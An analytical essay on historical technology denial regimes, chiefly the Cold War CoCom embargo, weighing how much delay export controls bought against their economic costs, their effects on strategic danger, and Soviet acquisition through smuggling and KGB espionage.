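# Historical Technology Denial Regimes and Their Effects on Strategic Danger

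## What technology denial is and how it could raise or lower danger

Technology denial is a state's attempt to keep another state from getting a technology, usually because the technology would help that state fight or threaten others. A denial regime is a sustained effort of this kind by one or more states, through export controls, the withdrawal of aid, sanctions or sabotage. The state being denied the technology is the target. Most targets have been rivals, but not all. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, describes how the United States has tried since the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, with tools ranging from treaties to preventive military action, and notes that it used them on friends as well as foes.

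Denial regimes also differ in their goals. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) distinguishes regimes meant to withhold a technology permanently from those meant only to delay it long enough to get the target to negotiate. A regime that fails to withhold a technology permanently may still achieve that delay.

Denial takes four main forms. One is a shared embargo list, in which several supplier states agree on the goods they will withhold and each polices its own firms. The main Cold War example was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), describe it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members met in Paris to negotiate the lists. Many of the listed goods were dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and military applications.

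A cut-off ends supplies or help that the target was already receiving. It can do more immediate damage than a refusal to begin, because the target has built its plans around the supplier, but the target keeps what it has learned. Sanctions restrict trade or finance more widely to press a government, and they affect technology because a weapons program needs money and imported parts. Usage varies, and *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026) counts export controls as a kind of sanction. Sabotage and bombing destroy equipment that the target already has.

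In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) treat the use of force as the important boundary between sanctions, which impose losses by peaceful, legal means, and economic warfare, which is armed attack on an adversary's economy. The target may see this boundary less clearly. The paper quotes Vladimir Putin's remark in March 2022 that Western sanctions were "akin to a declaration of war".

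### Schelling's test

In 1958 the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that the aim of such measures is "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them. He included that country's own loss of military strength in the costs. Merton quotes this standard in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

Withholding technology could weaken the state that withholds it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, written by a Cold War panel, explains how. Firms that lose foreign sales have less to invest and innovate less, and armed forces depend on some of that innovation. Quarrels over controls can also disrupt joint weapons development with allies. But delaying the target's military development saves the denying state some defense spending, which it can put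 to civilian use. Controls therefore have both military and economic harms and benefits. The panel found the overall case for controls compelling but concluded that it could not be reduced to a strict cost-benefit calculation.

Schelling's test covers only strength, which is one part of safety. A measure can weaken the target at a tolerable loss to the country imposing it and still leave both countries worse off, if the target becomes more willing to fight or continues its work in secret.

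### Four parts of strategic danger

Strategic danger is the risk of war or catastrophe. It depends on what the target of denial can do, how likely conflict is, how many states hold the technology independently, and how well outsiders can see what those states are doing. A denial regime can reduce the danger from some of these factors while increasing it from others.

States that deny technology usually focus on the target's capability. Goswami argues that denial works best when suppliers act together and concentrate on a few critical technologies that are slow and costly to reproduce. Even then, a target that trails can remain dangerous, because its weapons don't have to match the leader's to work. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union was a serious military threat to NATO for four decades even though it stayed behind the United States technologically.

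Denial can lower the chance of conflict by leaving the target too weak to expect a victory. It can also buy the denier time, which reduces the pressure to launch a preventive attack, an attack made now for fear of being relatively weaker later. But denial can also give the target a reason to attack preventively. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, model a strong state that holds back a weaker one's economic growth out of fear for its own security, and find that the weaker state may prefer war even while it is rising. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2018), in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, similarly find that a country that relies on imports may respond to a blockade by attacking the leading power or a region rich in resources. Broadberry and Harrison argue that economic pressure reduces a country's future fighting power but not its present power, which gives it a reason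 to fight now.

Denial should reduce the number of independent holders by reducing sales, unless the target builds its own version or buys from a supplier outside the regime. A state that learns to make a system, rather than buying it finished, doesn't need a seller for parts and repairs and can sell the system to others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues from earlier controls that even the possibility of denial led both allies and rivals to work on alternatives.

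How much substitution matters depends on why states acquire weapons. McGoldrick, in *Nuclear Trade Controls*, describes a long dispute between two camps. One stresses motives such as insecurity and prestige, and prefers security guarantees, norms and conditional peaceful nuclear trade. If this camp is right about a given country, denial leaves the motive in place and may strengthen it. The other camp stresses means and wants to withhold equipment and know-how, because trade would give the country the means to build weapons. McGoldrick thinks both views have merit, and they can both be true of one country at different times.

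Visibility gets the least attention of the four. A supplier knows what it shipped, may have engineers on the site, and can demand inspections as a condition of the sale. Refusing to sell gives up that access. It also gives the target a new reason to hide its purchases and workshops, and outsiders who cannot see a program may assume the worst about it. Licensing does produce some information, since exporters have to tell their government what they want to sell and to whom. The wider diplomatic effect is harder to judge. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023) observes that few people have asked how making China and Russia the main targets of US denial affects the prospects for cooperation.

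### Why a lag proves little by itself

The usual evidence that a denial regime worked is a lag, the number of years by which the target trails the leader. But the effect of controls is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that would have occurred without them. The lags under CoCom were large. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage, but nobody observed how large that lead would have been without the controls.

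There are good reasons to think it would have been large. The CIA's main explanations for the gap were all internal to the Soviet Union: rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that crowded out quality, managers with no incentive to take risks, and official worry that computers might weaken the state's control over information. Two years later, the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) similarly found that American managers spent much of the day learning what customers wanted, while Soviet managers struggled to secure materials and labor. Merton cites another CIA report, from 1986, which estimated a gap of eight to nine years in semiconductors and called export controls only "possibly" a factor.

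The 1985 assessment describes a case close to a natural experiment. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory suited to military systems. The contract included enough documentation for the Soviets to build copies of the plant. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Although nobody had denied the Soviet Union the technology, it lacked absorption, the ability to put acquired technology to use, spread it and improve on it. The Japanese firm had also stopped making that kind of memory by the year of the handover.

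The controls probably still had some effect. The CIA was explaining Soviet weakness rather than evaluating CoCom, so its list of causes could omit controls even if they mattered. The 1985 assessment also predicted that Soviet progress would depend heavily on Western and Japanese hardware, and concluded that more turnkey plants or detailed know-how could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. Withholding them presumably kept some of those gaps wider. But a country that wastes much of the technology it gets will lag far behind under any regime, which makes the controls look more effective than they are.

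A 1985 study sponsored by the Pentagon estimated that approving 79 rejected export applications would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year over 13 years. The National Academies panel was unpersuaded because the study did not account for whether the Soviets could get the items elsewhere or could have exploited them, and it treated every refused license as a successful denial.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that pressure had no effect because the target carried on. Broadberry and Harrison cite the 1943 Allied air attack on Schweinfurt, which destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry with no visible effect on war production. Germany had large stocks and could cut many inessential uses. But adapting this way takes resources and uses up reserves that will not be there the next time. A government that expects an embargo may also start adapting years before it begins,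 so comparing the years just before and just after the embargo misses part of the effect.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Increases in other parts of danger can offset the benefit of delay, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year before the target has a technology and 0.5% a year afterwards. The total risk is the sum of the yearly risks over 30 years.

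| Case | Years before acquisition | Years after | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial, acquisition at the end of year 5 | 5 × 0.1% | 25 × 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Three-year delay | 8 × 0.1% | 22 × 0.5% | 11.8% |
| Three-year delay, higher risk afterwards | 8 × 0.1% | 22 × 0.555% | 13.0% |
| Three-year delay, higher risk while waiting | 8 × 0.25% | 22 × 0.5% | 13.0% |

(Summing slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is about 12.2% in the first row and 11.2% in the second. The comparison comes out the same way.)

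The three-year delay lowers total risk by 1.2 points, or 0.4 points a year. If denial also makes the target more hostile, more secretive or less dependent on its suppliers, a resulting rise in the later risk from 0.5% to about 0.555% a year would cancel that reduction. In general, a delay of *d* years lowers total risk by *d* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly risks before and after acquisition. A lasting rise of *r* in the later yearly risk adds *r* multiplied by the years that remain. Because the reduction happens once and the increase recurs every year, a smaller rise can cancel the benefit over a longer horizon. Over 60 years, a rise to about 0.523% is enough to cancel the benefit of the same three-year delay.

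The counterfactual problem arises in estimating *d*, the delay the controls caused. If they caused only one year of a three-year lag, and the target's own failings caused the rest, the controls reduced the risk by 0.4 points, and a much smaller rise in hostility would cancel that benefit. A longer delay can offset larger side effects. Ten years would reduce the risk by 4 points, and the later risk would have to rise to about 0.77% a year to cancel that.

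### Nuclear and licensing terms

Many of the hardest cases concern nuclear technology, where the same machines can serve civilian and military purposes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3% to 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The usual tool is the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands. Most of the work comes early, so a state that has made reactor fuel has already done well over half of the enrichment needed to reach 90%. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the additional time to build it. It shrinks as the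 state's stock of partly enriched uranium grows.

A second route uses plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can then separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They can warn of diversion but cannot physically stop a government from doing it.

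Export controls work mostly through licenses. In the American system that the National Academies panel examined, an exporter first had to find its product's category on a government control list. Some goods could go to some countries under a general license, with no application. Others required the government's approval for each sale, or a bulk license covering many shipments, and the exporter had to keep records afterwards. Applications for individual licenses rose from 71,369 in fiscal 1981 to 122,606 in fiscal 1985. The United States also claimed authority over the resale of American goods by foreign firms. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce this extraterritorial control, a rule by which one state restricts what firms in other countries may sell. Licensing officials also worry about foreign availability, the existence of a comparable product from suppliers outside the controls.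 If the target can buy such a product, refusing a license may lose the exporter a sale while barely hindering the target.

The main historical cases, by date:

- 1940–41: the American embargo on Japan, first on scrap metal and later on oil.
- 1946: the end of American atomic cooperation with Britain.
- 1949–1994: CoCom, and the Soviet effort to get around it.
- 1957–1960: Soviet nuclear aid to China, from promise to withdrawal.
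- From 1974: tighter nuclear export controls after India's first test.
- 1970s–2003: pressure on the nuclear programs of South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Libya.
- 1980s–2010s: the denial of rocket engines and supercomputers to India, and of supercomputer parts to China.
- 1990s: American encryption controls, which Washington had largely dismantled by 2000.
- From 1999: stricter American controls on satellite exports.
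- From 2006: United Nations sanctions on Iran's nuclear program, on top of older American ones, followed by sabotage, killings and, in June 2025, Israeli and American bombing.
- From 2022: American controls on China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

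## CoCom: how a shared embargo list worked and how much delay it bought

CoCom grew out of private talks among the United States, Britain and France, which Washington extended to other West European governments from 1948. The Berlin crisis, the Communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic test made the talks more urgent. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), written for Congress while CoCom was still running, describes the regime in detail.

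The committee began work on January 1, 1950, with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia followed in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17 members. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods, stayed outside but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

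No treaty bound CoCom's members, and they probably had no written agreement. They had no legal duty to attend meetings or follow decisions. The secrecy suited governments that would have struggled to defend the embargo at home. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act let Washington end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc, though Washington never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid and the threat of losing aid was weakening, but the members stayed. In 1979 officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo still accepted the need to control military exports and complained mostly about the controls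 on dual-use goods.

### How a sale passed through the regime

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment, and was divided into three grades, called Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without the group's permission. They could sell List II goods up to a set quantity. They could sell List III goods freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale.

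Suppose a French firm wanted to sell a computer to a Soviet factory in the late 1970s. It applied to the French government, because CoCom issued no licenses and had no power to punish anyone. If the computer was on List I, the French delegation requested a one-time exception at the weekly meeting in Paris, and every other member government had to agree. In Washington, a committee from five departments, advised by the CIA, reviewed the request. If it could not settle the matter, the request went to up to two higher committees. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member, and Congress's auditors found that some American officials did not know they existed.

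If the computer contained American parts, the French firm might also need an American re-export license. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no other member claimed this power.

The members approved most requests for exceptions. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of it. The United States was the strictest member but filed about half the requests, which Europeans called hypocrisy. It filed so many because its firms led in computers and were often the only suppliers.

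The high approval rate doesn't prove that the embargo was loose, since firms had little reason to pursue sales they expected to be refused. Governments also avoided submitting awkward cases to CoCom, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Members could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, but did so only about 12 times in 30 years.

The members reviewed the lists every few years. Governments submitted proposals to add or drop items at least four months before a review, and others could answer with counterproposals. The members then discussed a draft in two rounds. They never published the results. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews. By their count, it grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August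 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then rose again and stood at 149 in March 1976.

The Korean War also led to a separate China Committee, ChinCom, which restricted trade with China and North Korea more severely than CoCom restricted trade with the Soviet Union. The members ended this "China differential" in 1957, four years after the armistice. Galeev and Sastry describe CoCom as part of a long competition with another superpower, and ChinCom as a punitive response to China's role in the war.

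By the mid-1980s CoCom's rules were looser for China than for the Soviet Union. The National Academies panel sampled American license applications and found that about two-thirds covered goods that any member could ship to China without asking CoCom, compared with only about a third for the Soviet bloc.

### Why the controls grew

Lind and Mastanduno argue that export controls tend to spread. The shared list had shrunk since 1952, but that doesn't disprove their argument, because the item counts stop in 1976, just before much of the expansion they describe. The counts also leave out the longer list that the United States kept for itself and pressed its partners to adopt. In 1987 the United States still controlled 27 categories of dual-use goods that CoCom did not.

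Part of the growth came from a new idea about what to control. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory task force under J. Fred Bucy argued that the American advantage lay less in products than in the know-how to design, make, test and maintain them. The Bucy Report recommended controls on manufacturing processes and on "keystone equipment", which the National Academies later described as critical machinery, such as sophisticated machine tools, needed to make other products. The task force worried more about turnkey factories, training and long technical exchanges than about routine sales.

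This approach might have replaced many product controls with a few on know-how, but the Pentagon used it to build the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered 15 broad areas and ran to 800 classified pages by the mid-1980s. The National Academies panel complained that the list lacked priorities and did not account for foreign availability. Know-how also serves both civilian and military production, so the new approach made the two harder to separate than they had been for finished goods. Several allied governments replied that they had no legal power to control know-how.

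The controls also came to cover more goods as manufacturers built computers into them. One American firm spent 910 days, from March 1983 to November 1985, getting a license to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The spectrometer was not on the control list, but its processors and disk drives were, even though several countries made such parts by the million. While the firm waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to the Soviet bloc.

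Presidents Carter and Reagan added more controls in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland. In July 1978, Carter refused a license for a Sperry-Univac computer for Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed himself the following April, but a French firm eventually won the contract. Partners who had joined an embargo on military technology objected to its use to reward and punish Soviet conduct.

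Opponents of détente in Congress publicized cases in which Western trade seemed to have helped the Soviet army. In the best-known case, the Kama River plant, which was built with Western equipment, made trucks that carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan. Officials learned that approving a sale was riskier for them than refusing one. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the Reagan administration's plans to strengthen controls, expand the list of critical technologies and influence the academic community.

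Removing items was much harder. A new Commerce Department office completed 20 assessments of whether foreign availability justified dropping a control, but the government had published only five by the time the National Academies panel wrote its report. A customs officer stationed abroad told the panel that his team spent most of its time chasing personal computers.

### The pipeline disputes

The allies had already quarreled over a pipeline in November 1962, when the United States tried to stop them from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for the Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It acted through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand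 its own pipe industry faster.

The larger dispute came in 1982, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, which the Reagan administration opposed. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign firms. The United States now banned European companies from selling equipment that incorporated American technology, even under contracts they had already signed. Any of their governments could have vetoed such an embargo in CoCom, but the United States bypassed that veto by applying its own controls outside its borders.

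Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister accused Washington of economic warfare against its allies. European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and honor their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

Some damage to American suppliers lasted longer. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the National Academies panel, visiting Europe a few years later, repeatedly heard that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States. Cost and delay were among the reasons given, but a bigger one was the view that American suppliers were unreliable, which the oil and gas controls had strengthened.

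CoCom survived the quarrel and outlasted the Soviet Union, but its members disbanded it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 participating states, including Russia, and is not directed at any particular country. Its members share a control list and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to license, so none can veto another's exports. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used these exchanges to gather intelligence.

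### How much of the lag CoCom caused

Most estimates of CoCom's effect estimate the Soviet lag and add a brief judgment about the controls. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. His figure covers the whole lead, including any part the controls did not cause, and he was assessing his own program. Philip Hanson studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

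In its 1986 report on semiconductors, the CIA called controls only "possibly" a factor and noted that Soviet imports of Western technology had narrowed the gap. Merton quotes former CIA economist James Noren, who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about controls. Washington often failed to get other suppliers to cooperate, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

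American intelligence agencies estimated in 1983 that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's (CIA, *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*). The National Academies panel put the lag for most dual-use technology at five to ten years in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet intelligence source to estimate how much acquisitions from the West had reduced the lead in microelectronics.

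| Estimate | Field | Lead over the Soviet Union | Judgment about cause or trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years | Controls contributed |
| CIA, 1983 estimate | Military technology in general | About 5 years, up to 15 in some computing | Lead had narrowed; Western technology helped considerably |
| Pentagon, mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s | Soviet acquisitions narrowed it |
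| CIA, 1986, cited by Merton | Semiconductors | 8–9 years | Controls "possibly" a factor |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years | Gap not closing |

The estimates differ by several years even for similar fields and dates. Mountain's estimate of the electronics lead in the late 1970s was less than half the Pentagon's estimate of the microelectronics lead in the mid-1970s. A decade later, the CIA's figure for semiconductors was well above the Pentagon's for microelectronics. The estimators may have measured different things, since a country can make a good chip in a laboratory long before it can mass-produce it. But experts who disagreed about the lag by several years could not detect a delay of two or three years.

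### The case that the Soviet Union held itself back

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could not have used much of what CoCom withheld. The Japanese-built memory factory in Yerevan ran at a small fraction of its capacity, and Merton reports that many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox sold the Soviet Union went unused. Years after that sale, a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

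Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archives that show ministries, factories and intelligence departments competing for the same Western machines. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Hanson found that imported chemical plants left the Soviet Union dependent on further imports. In one case, plant managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise.

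Copying is slow even under good conditions. The National Academies panel noted that American firms need much care and time to duplicate a product in their own foreign subsidiaries, even when they have every process detail. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, found serious difficulties in transplanting foreign computing into the Soviet system, even after a decade of massive transfers.

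Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that Western controls and Soviet choices both widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing. In her account, Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s. In 1967, within months of an American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe, the Soviet leadership shifted resources from its own designs to buying and copying foreign ones. Soviet progress then depended on what the West chose to release. If she is right, Western sales caused part of the lag, and a complete embargo might have left the Soviet Union with a stronger computer industry of its own, though perhaps not one that could catch up.

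There was still a case for controls despite poor absorption, because the Soviet military absorbed technology better than civilian industry did. The military had first claim on money, equipment and scientists, and the National Academies panel found that its weapons in the field were often as modern as Western ones. Some equipment was also valuable in small numbers. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve missile guidance. And if the Pentagon was right that acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics by about six years, access to Western technology mattered a good deal.

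These examples support keeping the embargo list short. The 79 refused sales in the Pentagon's 1985 study of the benefits of controls came from 2,000 applications, and the National Academies panel inferred that most of the benefit probably lay in a narrow range of technologies.

Analysts still disagree about whether the regime worked overall. Galeev and Sastry conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although much of their evidence concerns Soviet waste and weak enforcement. Asia Times (2022) traces Russia's current inability to make modern chips to the controls of the 1980s. But Russia had nearly three decades to recover after CoCom ended, and its failure to do so suggests deeper causes. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that controls worked may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them.

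Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members agreed on a narrow embargo, and accept that it plausibly helped preserve the Western lead when members coordinated well. Enforcement weakened in the 1970s and 1980s as members sought more exceptions and Soviet buyers and spies evaded the rules. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself".

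West European and Japanese officials had given a similar answer in 1979, when the Office of Technology Assessment asked whether anything would change without CoCom. Their general view was "yes, but not much", since they would keep national controls on military technology and the Soviet Union had few exports to pay for more imports. Many of them wanted to sell to the Soviet Union, so they had reason to play down the regime's value. Still, the evidence for a delay in a few fields, such as precision machinery and microelectronics, is stronger than the evidence for a general delay of several years.

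### The American bill

The National Academies panel also commissioned William Finan, an economic consultant, to estimate what the controls cost the United States. He put the direct cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Including the wider effects of lost sales and investment, the loss in national output came to about $17 billion.

| Component, 1985 | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to other non-Communist countries | 5.9 |
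| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs to firms | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Value of licenses denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on sales by foreign affiliates | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

Finan compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country ran the same controls. His figure therefore measures the cost of American controls being stricter and slower than allied ones, not the cost of denying technology to the Soviet Union. Nearly two-thirds of that cost came from lost trade with friendly and neutral countries.

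The National Academies panel did not base its recommendations on the estimate, which left out how well the controls worked and how they affected relations with allies. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who led the push for strict controls, dismissed the panel's members as interested parties because they included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The panel also included a former defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA, and its chairman was a former Air Force chief of staff.

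Better evidence of lost sales comes from a change in the rules on analytic instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the categories from licensing, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been during the relaxation, and 12% lower after the controls returned. This result is short-run and covers only one industry, but unlike Finan's total, it is based on a before-and-after comparison.

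### Whether a wider lead made war less likely

CoCom could do little about two of the four parts of strategic danger. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb before the regime existed, so the embargo came too late to keep it from becoming a nuclear state. CoCom also gave outsiders little view of Soviet programs. Buyers of some goods had to sign statements about how they would use them, but Western businessmen doubted that anyone could detect a diversion to military use. One American official said that receiving the signed letters "makes us feel good" but admitted that they had limited effect.

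CoCom's defenders argued that without it the Soviet Union would have been a more formidable military opponent. Some Europeans replied that trade in technology was stabilizing because it made the Soviet Union depend on the West, while an embargo pushed it toward self-sufficiency. Neither side could test its claim. The superpowers avoided war while CoCom existed, but both had nuclear weapons for almost all of that time, which gave them reason enough to be cautious under any trade policy.

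The length of the embargo list doesn't measure the embargo's effect either, because it changed with the political climate. Members lengthened the list during the Korean War and cut it by about a third between March and August 1954, after the fighting had ended.

A growing Western lead could also alarm Moscow. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Gannes, 1985) reported that Soviet leaders were learning "with some horror" how far they might fall behind in microelectronics, and that they might move vastly more resources from the civilian economy to the military. But nothing in the record of CoCom shows Soviet leaders considering a preventive attack for this reason.

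The effect on the risk of war also depends on which technology the target lacks. More accurate missiles make it easier to destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, which gives both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis. There is a good case, then, that withholding the precision grinders that improve missile accuracy made war less likely. The illegal Toshiba–Kongsberg sale gave the Soviet Union quieter submarines, which threatened Western ships. But submarines that are hard to find can also survive a first strike, so the side that has them has less reason to fire early.

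## How denied technology leaked to the Soviet Union

Soviet agencies got much of the Western technology they wanted without breaking any law. They read published research, sent scientists to conferences and bought goods that were not on any control list. A CIA white paper from April 1982, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes two huge floating drydocks that the Soviet Union bought from the West for civilian use. One went to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. No other drydock in either area could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers.

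Open literature was the largest source by volume. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, estimated that the Soviets collected roughly 100,000 technical documents a year, about 90% of them unclassified. NASA reports and contractor studies saved Soviet engineers years of research and testing on their own space shuttle.

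A Soviet factory could buy a computer under license, through a CoCom exception, and then put it to military use. When Soviet buyers could not get a license, they turned to front companies. *The Justification for Controls* (McMahon 1984), a speech by the CIA's deputy director, reported that the agency had identified some 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in illegal high-technology trade. Richard Mueller, a West German, ran one of the largest smuggling networks. In 1983 his companies bought seven American VAX computers, which the Soviets wanted for designing chips. The shipment went from the United States to a front company in South Africa, then to West Germany and Sweden, where customs officers seized much of it. The National Academies panel reported that some of the equipment still reached the Soviet Union.

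The penalties did little to discourage this trade. McMahon said fines rarely exceeded a few thousand dollars, while another West German, Werner Bruchhausen, netted $18 million from his own network in 1982.

The Soviet Union used espionage to get technology that no company would sell it. William Bell, a radar engineer at the American firm Hughes Aircraft, was short of money when he befriended a neighbor, a Polish intelligence officer who worked for a Polish-owned machinery company in Illinois. Over three years Bell sold him more than 20 classified reports for about $110,000, including material on the radar of the F-15 fighter. The National Academies panel judged espionage the most valuable route for the Soviet military, ahead of smuggling and legal purchases, and pointed out that export controls do nothing to stop it.

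### Directorate T and the Farewell documents

Soviet weapons designers in 12 industries sent requests for foreign technology to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated all Soviet weapons development. The VPK ranked the requests, often set a maximum price, and assigned them to collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence (GRU), the trade ministry and the East European intelligence services. It had about half a billion rubles a year to spend, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

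Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected science and technology, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in a field arm called Line X, often posing as science attachés or trade officials. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the directorate to 1963, while *Duping the Soviets*, Gus Weiss's 1996 article in a CIA journal, dates it to a reorganization in 1970. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, recalled that about a third of one 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. On a visit to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

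In the 1970s, a few American officials suspected an organized Soviet campaign, but the officials in charge of intelligence requirements told them there was no evidence. The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated what Line X collected. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), Vetrov had served in Paris and become disillusioned with Soviet life. In 1980 he contacted a French friend and offered to spy for France. He later passed secrets in Moscow by exchanging shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché.

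Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand told Reagan about them in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology-collection arm, and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. They also included the list of technology the Soviets wanted, showing which requests collectors had filled and which were still open.

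Weiss wrote that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that collectors across the whole VPK program fully or partly met about a third of requirements each year. The figures are compatible because Line X was only one collector and a request that failed one year could succeed the next. Between 1976 and 1980, the program fully met more than 3,500 requirements.

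The documents also recorded how much Soviet ministries believed they had saved. Aviation and radar engineers estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of work on a new radar. The National Academies panel warned that Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate such successes to their superiors.

### What the two famous estimates measured

In 1982 McMahon, a senior CIA official, said that the Soviets had obtained "some 75 percent" of their militarily significant Western items through their intelligence services. Within a few weeks of his statement, Inman, another senior CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that the figure was about 70% (Inman, 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). Neither explained how the CIA had counted the items. The Farewell documents, which the United States had by then, are a likely source.

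| Source and year | Share through intelligence services | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon, 1982 | About 75% | Militarily significant Western items |
| Inman, 1982 | About 70% | Militarily useful Western technology |
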